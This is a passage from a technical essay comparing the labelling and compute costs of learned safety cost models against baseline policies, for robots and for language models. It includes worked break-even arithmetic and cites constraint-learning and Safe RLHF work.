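Using a judge model with written instructions avoids most of this work. Samuel and colleagues had no Norwegian preference data, so they used a judge for the reward instead of fitting a reward model. A designer could write similar instructions for judging harm. This would replace most of the labelling with the computation needed to run the judge, though people would still have to check a sample of its verdicts.

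For robots, the two methods may need the same data. A designer can train a baseline policy to imitate recordings of a careful operator, or infer a constraint from the same recordings. The cost model then mainly adds computation, unless the recordings don't cover the rules that matter.

### Using one cost model for many policies

A cost model may be worth the time it takes to infer if several policies can use it. Suppose inferring a constraint takes 80 hours, while making a new baseline takes 20 hours for each robot. If training a policy takes equally long with either method, the total times are equal for four robots, and the cost model takes less time for five or more.

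Reusing a learned constraint doesn't remove the need to train each policy. *ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints expressed in logic, tested them in 18 newly generated environments and trained a new policy in each. The designer also has to plan for reuse. To move a constraint from the Ant robot to a point-shaped robot, Anwar and colleagues had to learn it again from the Ant's position alone, because the new robot had no legs and so lacked most of the Ant's sensor readings.

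A constraint learned from raw states also depends on how the robot moves, so it may be wrong for another robot. Qadri and colleagues compare this to learning a value function instead of a reward function. As a remedy, they suggest combining constraints from several robots. With five robots, the one-off 80 hours in the example become 400, and the cost model breaks even only after 20 policies.

For language models, the baseline is usually the model from which training starts, so it takes no extra work to make and a shared cost model saves nothing there. The cost model can use less computation than a reference model if it is much smaller than the policy and has no critic. But the designer would still need a reason to trust it without a distance limit, since its errors are known only for replies like those it was trained on.

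A new language model writes different replies, so the old labels may no longer show how accurate the cost model is. Partly for this reason, Dai and colleagues collected new labels in every round of Safe RLHF. Checking 500 pairs of replies from the new model would take 25 to 33 hours at the Norwegian annotators' pace, far less time than labelling a new training set.
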